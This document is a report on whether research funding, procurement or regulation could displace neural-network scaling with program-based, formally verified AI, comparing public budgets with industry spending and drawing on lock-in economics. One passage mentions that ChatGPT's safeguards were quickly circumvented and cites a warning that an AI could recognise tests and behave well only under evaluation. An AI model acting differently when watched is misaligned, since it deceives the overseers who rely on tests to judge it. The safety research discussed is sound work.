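# Whether funders and governments can shift which approach to AI dominates

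## What it would mean to change the dominant approach to AI

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) runs on neural networks, which are mathematical functions controlled by a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters by repeatedly feeding the network examples and adjusting the values to reduce its errors. Over roughly the past decade, developers have found that they can improve networks mainly by giving them more computation, data and parameters. This strategy is called scaling, and industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

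Scaling has become a paradigm, meaning a shared way of building AI systems with its own methods, tools, hardware and trained people. An older rival, the program-based approach, puts a system's knowledge and decisions in explicit programs that people or software can read and check. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum that runs from people writing every fact and skill as code to a network learning nearly everything from data. Some people who worry about AI safety would like the program-based approach to displace scaling, and hope that research funders and governments could make that happen. Whether they could depends a good deal on what would count as displacing it.

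### One task, done by a network and by a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained a network to add two ten-digit binary numbers. It reads the numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and keeps only two values in memory from each pair to the next. They trained it until it got every sum right in a test batch of 65,536. But its parameters look like random numbers, and someone who inspected them would find nothing resembling a rule for addition.

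The researchers then went looking for the rule. They recorded the state of the network's memory about 10,000 times and found that the points fell into four tight clusters. Four is what one would expect if the memory held two yes-or-no facts, and it did: the digit to write down, and whether to carry a one. Having decoded the memory, they searched for the shortest formulas that reproduced the network's behaviour, and got a program of about a dozen lines. Its core is two instructions, which it repeats for each pair of digits *s* and *t*:

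- digit to write = carry XOR *s* XOR *t*
- next carry = 1 if carry + *s* + *t* is greater than 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program first adds the right-hand digits, 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds the left-hand digits, 1 and 0, and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again. Finally, it writes the carry, which gives 100, or 4. Children learn the same method at school in base ten.

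Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or, as here, fits a set of examples. Extracting the program from a trained network is an unusual method. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), the field began with logic-based searches, moved to searches guided by neural networks, and now relies on language models that write code from plain-language descriptions.

Once the program is readable, a further step becomes possible. Michaud and colleagues translated theirs into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that its output equals the true sum for every pair of ten-digit inputs. This is formal verification: mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. With ten digits there are only about a million possible pairs, so a patient tester could simply have tried them all. With 64 digits there are about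 3 × 10³⁸, and no amount of testing would cover more than a speck of them, whereas a proof can cover the lot. (They describe their own proof as holding for any binary numbers, though the code they published fixes the length at ten.)

Networks that have learned addition from examples tend to fail on numbers longer than those in their training. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a complete collapse beyond that length, but this doesn't always happen. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers, the type of network behind language models, struggled with longer numbers when trained only on addition, but handled them when also trained on related tasks with longer inputs.

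Addition makes the program-based approach look better than it is, however. Michaud and colleagues' extraction method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks. It failed on addition in base 3, which the network had also learned perfectly. Large networks are much harder to interpret than these. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of the company's models had shifted away from trying to explain them fully, towards safety work expected to be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

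Most tasks, unlike addition, also lack a perfect specification. A proof about a program is only as good as the statement it proves and the model of the machine or the world that it assumes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says an assessor should examine, among other things, whether the verified model matches the real system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that the specification has become the bottleneck (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

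### Why some safety researchers prefer programs

Testing can find failures, but it cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper also warns that an AI system could tell a test from real use and behave well only in the test. A proof covers every case that its specification and its model of the world describe, including cases nobody thought to try. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, whose proofs a 300-line Python program can check. People would therefore not need to trust the AI that found a proof, because even the most intelligent system cannot prove something false.

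All this is of little use if programs cannot do what networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They think networks succeed because they learn well, and that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. No one has yet shown this for anything close to a frontier model. If it is false, no amount of funding can bring about a full change of paradigm, though funders might still achieve something more modest.

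### Three senses of "dominant"

Calling an approach to AI dominant can mean that the most capable systems use it, that it takes up most of the research effort (measured in money, computing time and careers), or that it is the one people use where failure is dangerous, as in flight control or medical devices.

Scaling clearly dominates in the first two senses. The third is less settled, because such systems have to pass strict safety certification and some already use explicit software. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a proof that its code meets its specification. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

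Funding or regulation could change AI in one of these senses but not the other two. A regulator might require proofs in flight software without drawing any researchers away from the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. A government might fund a lot of academic work on program synthesis while every leading system remained a scaled network.

### Five outcomes a funder might achieve

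| Outcome | The world afterwards | Where dominance changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The most capable general AI systems are program-based, and scaled networks no longer lead | Capability first, the rest probably following |
| Hybrid | Leading systems combine networks with explicit programs or logic, and the explicit part carries decisions that people rely on | Capability and research effort, both in part |
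| Protected niche | Rules or buyers reserve some dangerous uses for program-based systems, while scaled networks lead elsewhere | Dangerous uses only |
| Alternative kept alive | Program-based research retains enough people, tools and results to grow later, though little depends on it yet | Nowhere yet |
| No effect | Scaling dominates just as it would have done anyway | Nowhere |

The hybrid outcome needs the most careful definition, because a loose enough one would make nearly every commercial system a hybrid already. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with explicit logic or programs. Designers can split a task into neural and symbolic modules, and the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) emphasises that people can then inspect how the modules fit together. *CLARA*, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, funds tight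 integration of learning and reasoning, which it distinguishes from what it describes as the usual industry practice of tacking reasoning tools onto a language model. Here, a system therefore counts as a hybrid only if explicit logic or programs determine some of its decisions, which excludes a chatbot with a calculator attached.

Even people who build program-based systems often want to combine them with neural networks rather than replace neural networks. Case and Danger built a program-search system without a neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They say the field should not go back to purely symbolic AI.

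A protected niche and an alternative kept alive can both look like a small field outside the mainstream, but a niche has users who depend on its results. If a hospital or an air force has to use verified software, that software has a niche, with customers who will pay to maintain it. A research group with no such users makes it possible to switch approaches later if scaling stalls or proves too dangerous. Ndea, a laboratory that hopes to merge deep learning with program synthesis, had a team of 15, according to its Y Combinator company profile, *Ndea*. A group of that size can preserve and extend a set of ideas, but it does not by itself change what the rest of the industry builds.

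### When a network writes and proves the program

One case that has quickly become important does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where testers normally feed in random data to provoke a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs establish that the program will exit normally for inputs under 64 megabytes, within a modelled computer. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) judges that AI has now made formal verification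 mainstream but warns that verified systems still have bugs.

If neural networks write the programs that people deploy, the result could count as a success for either programs or scaling. Tegmark and Omohundro foresaw this arrangement in 2023 and regarded it as the route to safe AI. Networks would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, but the systems people deployed would generally not be networks.

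A verified program written by a neural network counts as a hybrid. The program makes the decisions once it is running, which is a real change. But every new program still needs a network to write it, and a better network writes and proves more, so scaling keeps its lead in capability and research effort and may well extend it. Verified programs would replace scaling only if they took over the general work that people now run networks to do directly.

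The 123 libraries are ordinary software, and proving them safe does not change how anyone builds AI. A verified program counts as a hybrid only if it does a job that an AI model would otherwise do, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning a supply chain.

### Three levers, and what would have happened without them

Public agencies and philanthropists can fund research through grants, prizes, fellowships or whole programmes. This funding first affects research effort, and it affects the most capable systems only if the research succeeds and developers adopt the results. A government can also require that the AI it buys come with proofs, or make decisions that its staff can inspect. Regulation can extend these requirements to buyers who would not have set them themselves. Purchasing and regulation most directly affect dangerous uses. They would affect the leading systems only if the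 market they created were large enough for frontier developers to redesign their products around it.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose about the strongest form of regulation imaginable. Makers of powerful computing hardware would have to ensure that it did not run any code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy experts before it may sell a drug. They expect the requirement to draw private money into safety research, much as drug approval draws it into clinical trials.

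The effect of any of these levers is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating this difference is the counterfactual test, and the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the funding is the funding's additionality. ARIA's remit includes a version of this test. In Ammann's words, a programme should aim at something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention".

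If a programme pays 100 researchers to work on program synthesis, and 70 of them would have done so anyway on other money, it has added 30 researchers, or perhaps fewer if it hired some of them away from a similar project. Or suppose that in five years most flight software comes with proofs that a language model wrote. Anthropic and Theorem were already producing AI-written proofs at scale in 2026, so a funder who had backed such work would have to show that its money made the change come sooner or go further before taking credit for it.

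A simple before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect. If program-based research would have shrunk without grants, then keeping the field the same size for ten years is a success, but the comparison would show no change. This makes keeping an alternative alive the hardest of the five outcomes to detect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the lever, so any estimate of additionality depends on a substitute: a similar field that received no money, a country that chose differently, or a model.

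## How public and philanthropic programmes compare with industry spending

Ammann gives the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as £59 million from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is spending nearly twice as much, €125 million over 24 months, on a competition called Next Frontier AI. According to SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026), ten teams receive up to €3 million each, up to six of them then receive €8 million more each, and up to three finalists receive another €15.5 million each. Most of the approaches SPRIND lists, such as AI for robots and systems that keep learning after release, look like new kinds of neural network rather than explicit programs.

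CLARA, DARPA's programme for combining learning with logical reasoning, has no fixed total budget. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) caps each award at $2 million over two years. Asked whether to expect 4, 8 or 16 teams, the agency replied that the number would depend on the proposals and the available funds. Sixteen teams at the cap would cost $32 million.

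Philanthropic spending on AI safety is harder to total, because the richest foundations also fund many other things. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder of AI safety research, made a $36 million grant to the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, granted about $41 million in 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). An AI-written digest on the Chinese site Sina Finance, *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), reports that $40.5 million went to 208 American nonprofits, mainly for community work. If the digest is right, almost none of the 2025 money can have gone to AI safety. It also reports $1 billion in new grant commitments over eight months of 2026, but the foundation's plans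 cover medical research as well as AI safety, so that figure is at best a loose upper limit on its safety funding.

Industry spending is usually measured by capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure that the four largest spenders told investors in October 2026 to expect for the year.

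| Funder or company | Sum | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Ammann |
| SPRIND, Next Frontier AI | €125 million | 24 months from July 2026 | SPRIND |
| DARPA, CLARA | Up to $2 million per award | Two years | DARPA |
| Coefficient Giving, one grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | Reported September 2026 | Stan |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | About $41 million granted | 2025 | EconoTimes |
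| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1 billion committed | Eight months of 2026 | 理财随手记 |
| Amazon, capital expenditure | $220 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet (Google), capital expenditure | $195–205 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft, capital expenditure | $170 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Meta, capital expenditure | $135–145 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| The four companies together | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |

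ARIA's is the programme closest to the program-based approach whose total is known, so it makes a natural yardstick. Taking a pound as $1.33:

- £59 million over 3.5 years is about £17 million, or $22 million, a year.
- $730 billion ÷ $22 million is about 33,000.

For every dollar ARIA spends on Safeguarded AI in an average year, the four companies spend roughly $30,000 on capital expenditure. They spend the equivalent of the programme's entire budget in a little under an hour. Adding SPRIND's programme and sixteen full CLARA awards would lower the ratio to between 6,000 and 7,000 to one, but would include a lot of research that has nothing to do with programs.

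### What the capital expenditure buys

The 30,000 figure is arithmetically correct, but it is a poor guide to the contest between approaches because most of the $730 billion does not pay for research. Some of it isn't for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went to its other businesses. The money also buys assets that last for years. Google expects its servers to work for about six years and its data centres for between seven and forty, whereas a research programme has to pay its researchers' salaries every year.

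Much of the new capacity is for paying customers. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-resourced frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose posts and adverts for social media probably used much of the rest. The frontier developers also use part of their share to answer users' questions, so their research took well under half of the total. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its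 usual data, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

The developers' own computing bills give a better comparison. They can't be added to the capital expenditure, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from the companies that build the data centres. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

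That puts Anthropic's research computing between $4.5 billion, if "most" means just over half, and about $6 billion, if customers took nearly a third and all the rest counts as research. At that rate the company would spend $9–12 billion a year on research computing, or 400 to 530 times ARIA's yearly average. This was out of date by the third quarter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's total computing bill for those three months at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

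How a developer divides its research computing matters too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separated the final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, from everything that comes before them. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research computing from stock market filings. They then estimated what the final runs had cost from the number of operations each model needed. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

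| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is particularly uncertain. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on other work, such as experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models they never released.

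Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders should be able to skip some of this exploration by learning from them what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, so they call the evidence inconclusive. If their reasoning is right, a laboratory trying to build a program-based rival to the leading models is at a disadvantage, because it has nobody to copy. It would spend most of its money finding out what works, even if the finished system turned out to be cheap.

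Developers also use some of their research computing power for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's computing use. Safety work took about 6% of the research total in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At the company's first-half rate of spending, 6% is $10 million to $14 million for the week, or about half of what ARIA spends on Safeguarded AI in an average year. Anthropic decided what to count as safety work, and presumably most of it aims to make neural networks safer. A researcher who cares about safety and wants a lot of computing power therefore has a strong reason to work on neural networks.

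### What one training run costs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This gives outsiders an unusual chance to estimate what a frontier model costs. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest models could have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

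The price of a run of 10²⁶ operations depends on how many useful operations a chip performs each second and what an hour on that chip costs. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and $2 an hour:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

That would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. This assumes they run at about 40% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the first stage of training, on a version of the chip with slower connections, and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Combining these assumptions gives a cost of about $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If it accounted for half of the operations and ran at 10% of the maximum speed, the run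 would cost about $350 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips do more work for the money, which would lower the cost.

The $140 million excludes salaries, data and the experiments that made the run possible. If final runs took the same share of research computing spending as at OpenAI in 2024, spending $140 million on them would imply a total research computing bill of about $1.5 billion. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, so a newcomer without the algorithms Anthropic already had would also need more operations to get the same result.

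Even so, a government could afford $140 million. SPRIND's whole programme would just about cover it, and ARIA's would cover more than half. A single CLARA award would cover far less, since teams have to pay for their own computing out of the $2 million. A team that spent all of it on computing could buy a million chip-hours, or about a seventieth of the run.

| What is compared with ARIA's yearly average of $22 million | Sum | Multiple |
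|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2026 | $730 billion | 33,000 |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 2,200 |
| Anthropic's research computing, at the rate of early 2026 | $9–12 billion a year | 400–530 |
| Z.ai's research computing, one year | $216 million | 10 |
| MiniMax's research computing, one year | $141 million | 6 |
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | 6 |

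For a funder who wants a program-based system to overtake the leading models, Anthropic's spending on research computing is probably the fairest comparison, because the developer of a leading system has to pay for its own exploration. Even by that comparison, industry spending is several hundred times larger. The bottom three rows are more encouraging, but they describe either companies that could learn from the leaders or the last step of a much longer process.

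### Private money for other approaches

Investors already put far more money into alternatives to mainstream AI than SPRIND does. SPRIND cites three European companies, AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, as evidence that Europe can raise "billion-dollar rounds" in AI. A single billion-dollar round is about seven times the size of SPRIND's entire programme. The agency calls its money a launchpad and plans to help the programme's three winners raise up to €1 billion each.

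AMI Labs works on neural networks that learn to predict how the physical world behaves, Ineffable Intelligence on learning by trial and error, and Recursive Superintelligence on AI that improves AI. All three companies depart from the usual way of building language models, but they still rely on neural networks rather than explicit programs, so they can use much of the same hardware and hire many of the same people as language model developers.

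Ndea is the closest thing to a private bet on program synthesis. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, founded it in January 2025 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* quotes Chollet as seeing "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, but gives no figure for the company's funding.

There are two possible explanations for why these billion-dollar rounds went to neural networks rather than explicit programs. Investors may doubt that program synthesis can compete, in which case a public funder would be betting against people with a strong incentive to be right. Or they may think it could work but that they wouldn't profit from it, since anyone can reuse an openly published proof tool, and the safety of an AI system benefits many people who never pay for it. Economists regard such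 benefits as a standard reason for public funding. A funder's case for stepping in depends heavily on which explanation is right, and we can't tell from the sums alone.

### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

Safety philanthropy could soon grow a great deal. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has separately pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. For every $100 billion of Anthropic's market value, the company's pledge is worth $5 billion, more than sixty times ARIA's whole budget for Safeguarded AI. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

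Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection covers giving of every kind and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 1% of it went to program-based research, which nobody has promised, the field would gain $400 million a year, about eighteen times ARIA's yearly average. Donors who made their money from neural networks may well prefer to make those networks safer, and there are many respectable arguments for doing so.

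Stan also points out that funding for independent scrutiny of the AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The same is true of funding for an alternative approach. If scaling stalled, the companies' shares would probably fall, and donations with them, just when an alternative was most needed. If scaling kept succeeding, there would be plenty of money, but the alternative would have a much stronger competitor to overtake. A foundation that kept its shares would depend for its wealth on the approach it was paying others to replace, though it could largely avoid this problem by selling them early.

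### How much the ratios matter

No programme in the table could outspend the frontier developers, even if it were ten times larger. Program-based systems will therefore lead only if the companies and their investors move their own money into them, which they might do because of a striking research result, a large customer or a legal requirement.

Industry spending also makes a fixed grant worth less. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. A CLARA award that could buy a million chip-hours at $2 an hour buys about 770,000 at $2.60. Researchers have also become more expensive, and Epoch AI mentions the enormous pay packages that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered to leading researchers. A grant-maker paying university salaries has to rely on people who prefer the work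 to the money, and there may not be many of them.

But program-based research may not need much money. Case and Danger's program-search system cost almost nothing to run, though it failed on most of its puzzles. Public programmes can also use what industry has paid for. ARIA is building tools for AI agents but does not have to pay to train the models behind them, so it can do more with its £59 million each time those models improve. Programmes that do this depend on the companies whose approach some supporters hoped to displace.

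Funders don't need to match industry spending to keep an alternative approach alive. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, ARIA's yearly average could pay for about 90 of them, six times the size of Ndea's team. In a field that small, the effect of funding depends mainly on whether it continues and whether people would have done the work without it.

The gap may widen more slowly than it has recently. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, but their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, has fallen by 70% in a year. Epoch AI expects growth in the frontier developers' computing power to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy. But a slowdown would not put anyone else in the lead. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips could keep growing for years, the chips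 would keep improving, and researchers would still find better ways to train networks on them.

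## Economic models of technologies that are hard to displace

Public funders cannot match industry's spending on scaling, but they might not need to. If a new approach could keep growing on its own once started, a funder would only need to pay for the start. Economists have worked out when this can happen, mostly by studying keyboards, railways and clean energy.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

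The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, that each become more valuable as more people adopt them, for instance because engineers learn from experience. People arrive in random order, choose one technology and keep it for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, explains the 1989 version of the model with these values, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B:

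- People who prefer A value it at 10 + 0.1*a*, and value B at 8 + 0.1*b*.
- People who prefer B value it at 10 + 0.1*b*, and value A at 8 + 0.1*a*.

At first everyone chooses their favourite, and A's lead (*a* − *b*) moves up and down like the score in a long series of coin tosses. But someone who prefers B will choose A once 8 + 0.1*a* is more than 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A's lead passes 20. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B likewise wins if it gets more than 20 ahead. On average, one of them gets that far ahead after a little over 400 adoptions. This is called lock-in, which means that a technology stays dominant because earlier adoption has made switching too costly. Neither technology is better overall, so the winner depends on who happened to arrive early.

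Suppose a government wants to bring B back when A's lead has reached 100. That lead is worth 10 to every new user, so choosing B would lose 10 − 2 = 8 for someone who prefers B and 10 + 2 = 12 for someone who prefers A. A subsidy of 5 changes nobody's choice. With a subsidy of 9, people who prefer B choose it but everyone else still chooses A, so the lead stays at around 100 and the government has to keep paying forever. Only a subsidy of more than 12 gets everyone to choose B and makes the lead shrink.

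Once B is more than 20 ahead, it needs no more subsidy. The total cost of reaching that lead depends heavily on when the government starts paying. The table is based on the assumptions that the two groups arrive in equal numbers and that the government pays each person just enough to make them choose B.

| A's lead at the start | First payment to someone who prefers B | First payment to someone who prefers A | Total bill, roughly |
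|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 150 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | 525 |
| 200 | 18 | 22 | 2,030 |

In an undecided market, the government can secure B's victory for about the value of a single adoption. If A leads by 100, the cost is fifty times as high. Doubling that lead nearly quadruples the cost, because the government has to make more and larger payments.

Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, whereas large ones drive out the winner, so a government that wants to keep both alive has little room for error. But he added that both can survive if the gains from adoption eventually run out, because the leader then stops pulling away. By this reasoning, program-based AI could keep a niche without permanent support if scaling plateaued soon enough.

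In AI, the adopters are the laboratories and companies that decide which approach to build on. Nobody has measured how much more valuable an approach becomes to the next laboratory when one laboratory adopts it, so the numbers are only illustrative.

### Whether markets really get stuck

Arthur also thought that a market could lock in the worse technology. In an example that Puffert reproduces, everyone has the same tastes and chooses between two technologies. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B is worth 4 at first and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. But B would have been worth more than A after 30 adoptions. Over 100 adoptions, A produces a total value of about 1,500, and B would have produced about 1,900.

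The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that somebody would notice the missed opportunity and profit from it. If a company owned B, it could pay the first adopter 6 to choose it, the next one slightly less, and so on until the twentieth. The payments would total about 63, which the company could recover by charging later users. If nobody knew that B would turn out better, choosing A was bad luck rather than a mistake. And if switching would cost more than it gained, staying with A is the right decision. Harmful lock-in therefore occurs only when somebody knows about the better technology but nobody manages to profit from it, which Liebowitz and Margolis think is rare.

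They support this with the history of video recorders. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format began outselling it within months of its launch in 1977. VHS cassettes were bigger and could record for longer, which buyers wanted. The QWERTY keyboard, the best-known example of lock-in, also turned out to be weaker evidence than it first seemed. As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis found studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak keyboard at no more than 2–6%.

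The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the sceptics had defined lock-in so narrowly that it was bound to be rare. They counted only cases where people refuse an improvement that would leave them better off even after all the costs of switching. But those costs may be high only because of an earlier choice that could have gone differently. David also pointed out that a government can sometimes fix what private companies cannot. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he asked why only those who claim that markets go wrong should have to prove their case, when the sceptics had never shown that markets end up close to the best outcome.

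For AI, the objection is weaker than it was for video recorders, because no company owns the program-based approach, so none could charge everyone who later used it. The push would also start late. In Arthur's second example, if A already had 100 adopters, the owner of B would have to spend about 435 instead of 63. But nobody knows whether programs would overtake networks if more people worked on them, so Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly say that there is no known mistake to correct.

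People who want to displace scaling for safety reasons do not need to settle this dispute, because scaling could be the best choice for everyone who builds or buys AI and still put other people at risk. Economists usually analyze this kind of harm to outsiders the way they analyze pollution.

### Where researchers choose to work

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use a clean input, such as solar power, or a dirty one, such as coal. Its model is the standard one of directed technical change, the theory of how prices, subsidies and past progress steer research towards one technology or another. Researchers in the model work on whichever input promises them more profit and ignore the damage from pollution.

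A more advanced technology gives each new discovery a better base to build on. It also makes the input it produces cheaper, which lowers the profit on each unit but attracts more buyers. In the model, the effects of the better base and the lower price cancel out, so researchers choose the technology with the larger market. If the inputs from two technologies can easily replace each other, buyers switch to the cheaper one, and researchers follow. If people need both together, like cars and tyres, progress on one increases demand for the other, and researchers move to the less advanced one.

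The elasticity of substitution (ε) measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ε is 3, buyers respond to a 1% fall in one input's relative price by using about 3% more of it relative to the other. If the leading technology is *G* times as advanced as the other, research on it is more profitable by a factor of *G* raised to the power (1 − α)(ε − 1), where α is the share of production that comes from machines rather than labour. The table assumes that α is one third and that researchers are equally likely to succeed on either technology. It omits a small adjustment for discoveries made in the current period.

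| Elasticity | How much better research on the leader pays, if it is 2 times as advanced | If it is 10 times as advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (people need both) | 0.8 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.2 (poor substitutes) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 (good substitutes) | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 10 (near-perfect substitutes) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

If two technologies are good substitutes and there is a tenfold gap between them, a subsidy must make research on the lagging one pay 22 times as well as it otherwise would to attract researchers. But the subsidy can be temporary, because once the lagging technology overtakes the leader, research on it pays better even without support.

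When the clean and dirty inputs are poor substitutes, a much smaller subsidy moves researchers to clean technology, and they still stay after it ends. But the economy keeps using more of the dirty input as it grows. With these numbers, a temporary subsidy can prevent an environmental disaster only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1.5. Below that, a government has to keep intervening. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a research subsidy with a carbon tax, because a tax alone would have to be very high.

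Delay does more economic harm the longer it lasts, because the gap between the technologies keeps growing. If each technology advances equally fast when all the researchers work on it, every year of delay adds a year of catching up. The economy grows slowly while the lagging technology catches up, because researchers are improving something that is not yet the best available. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that a government should redirect research immediately when the inputs are close enough substitutes.

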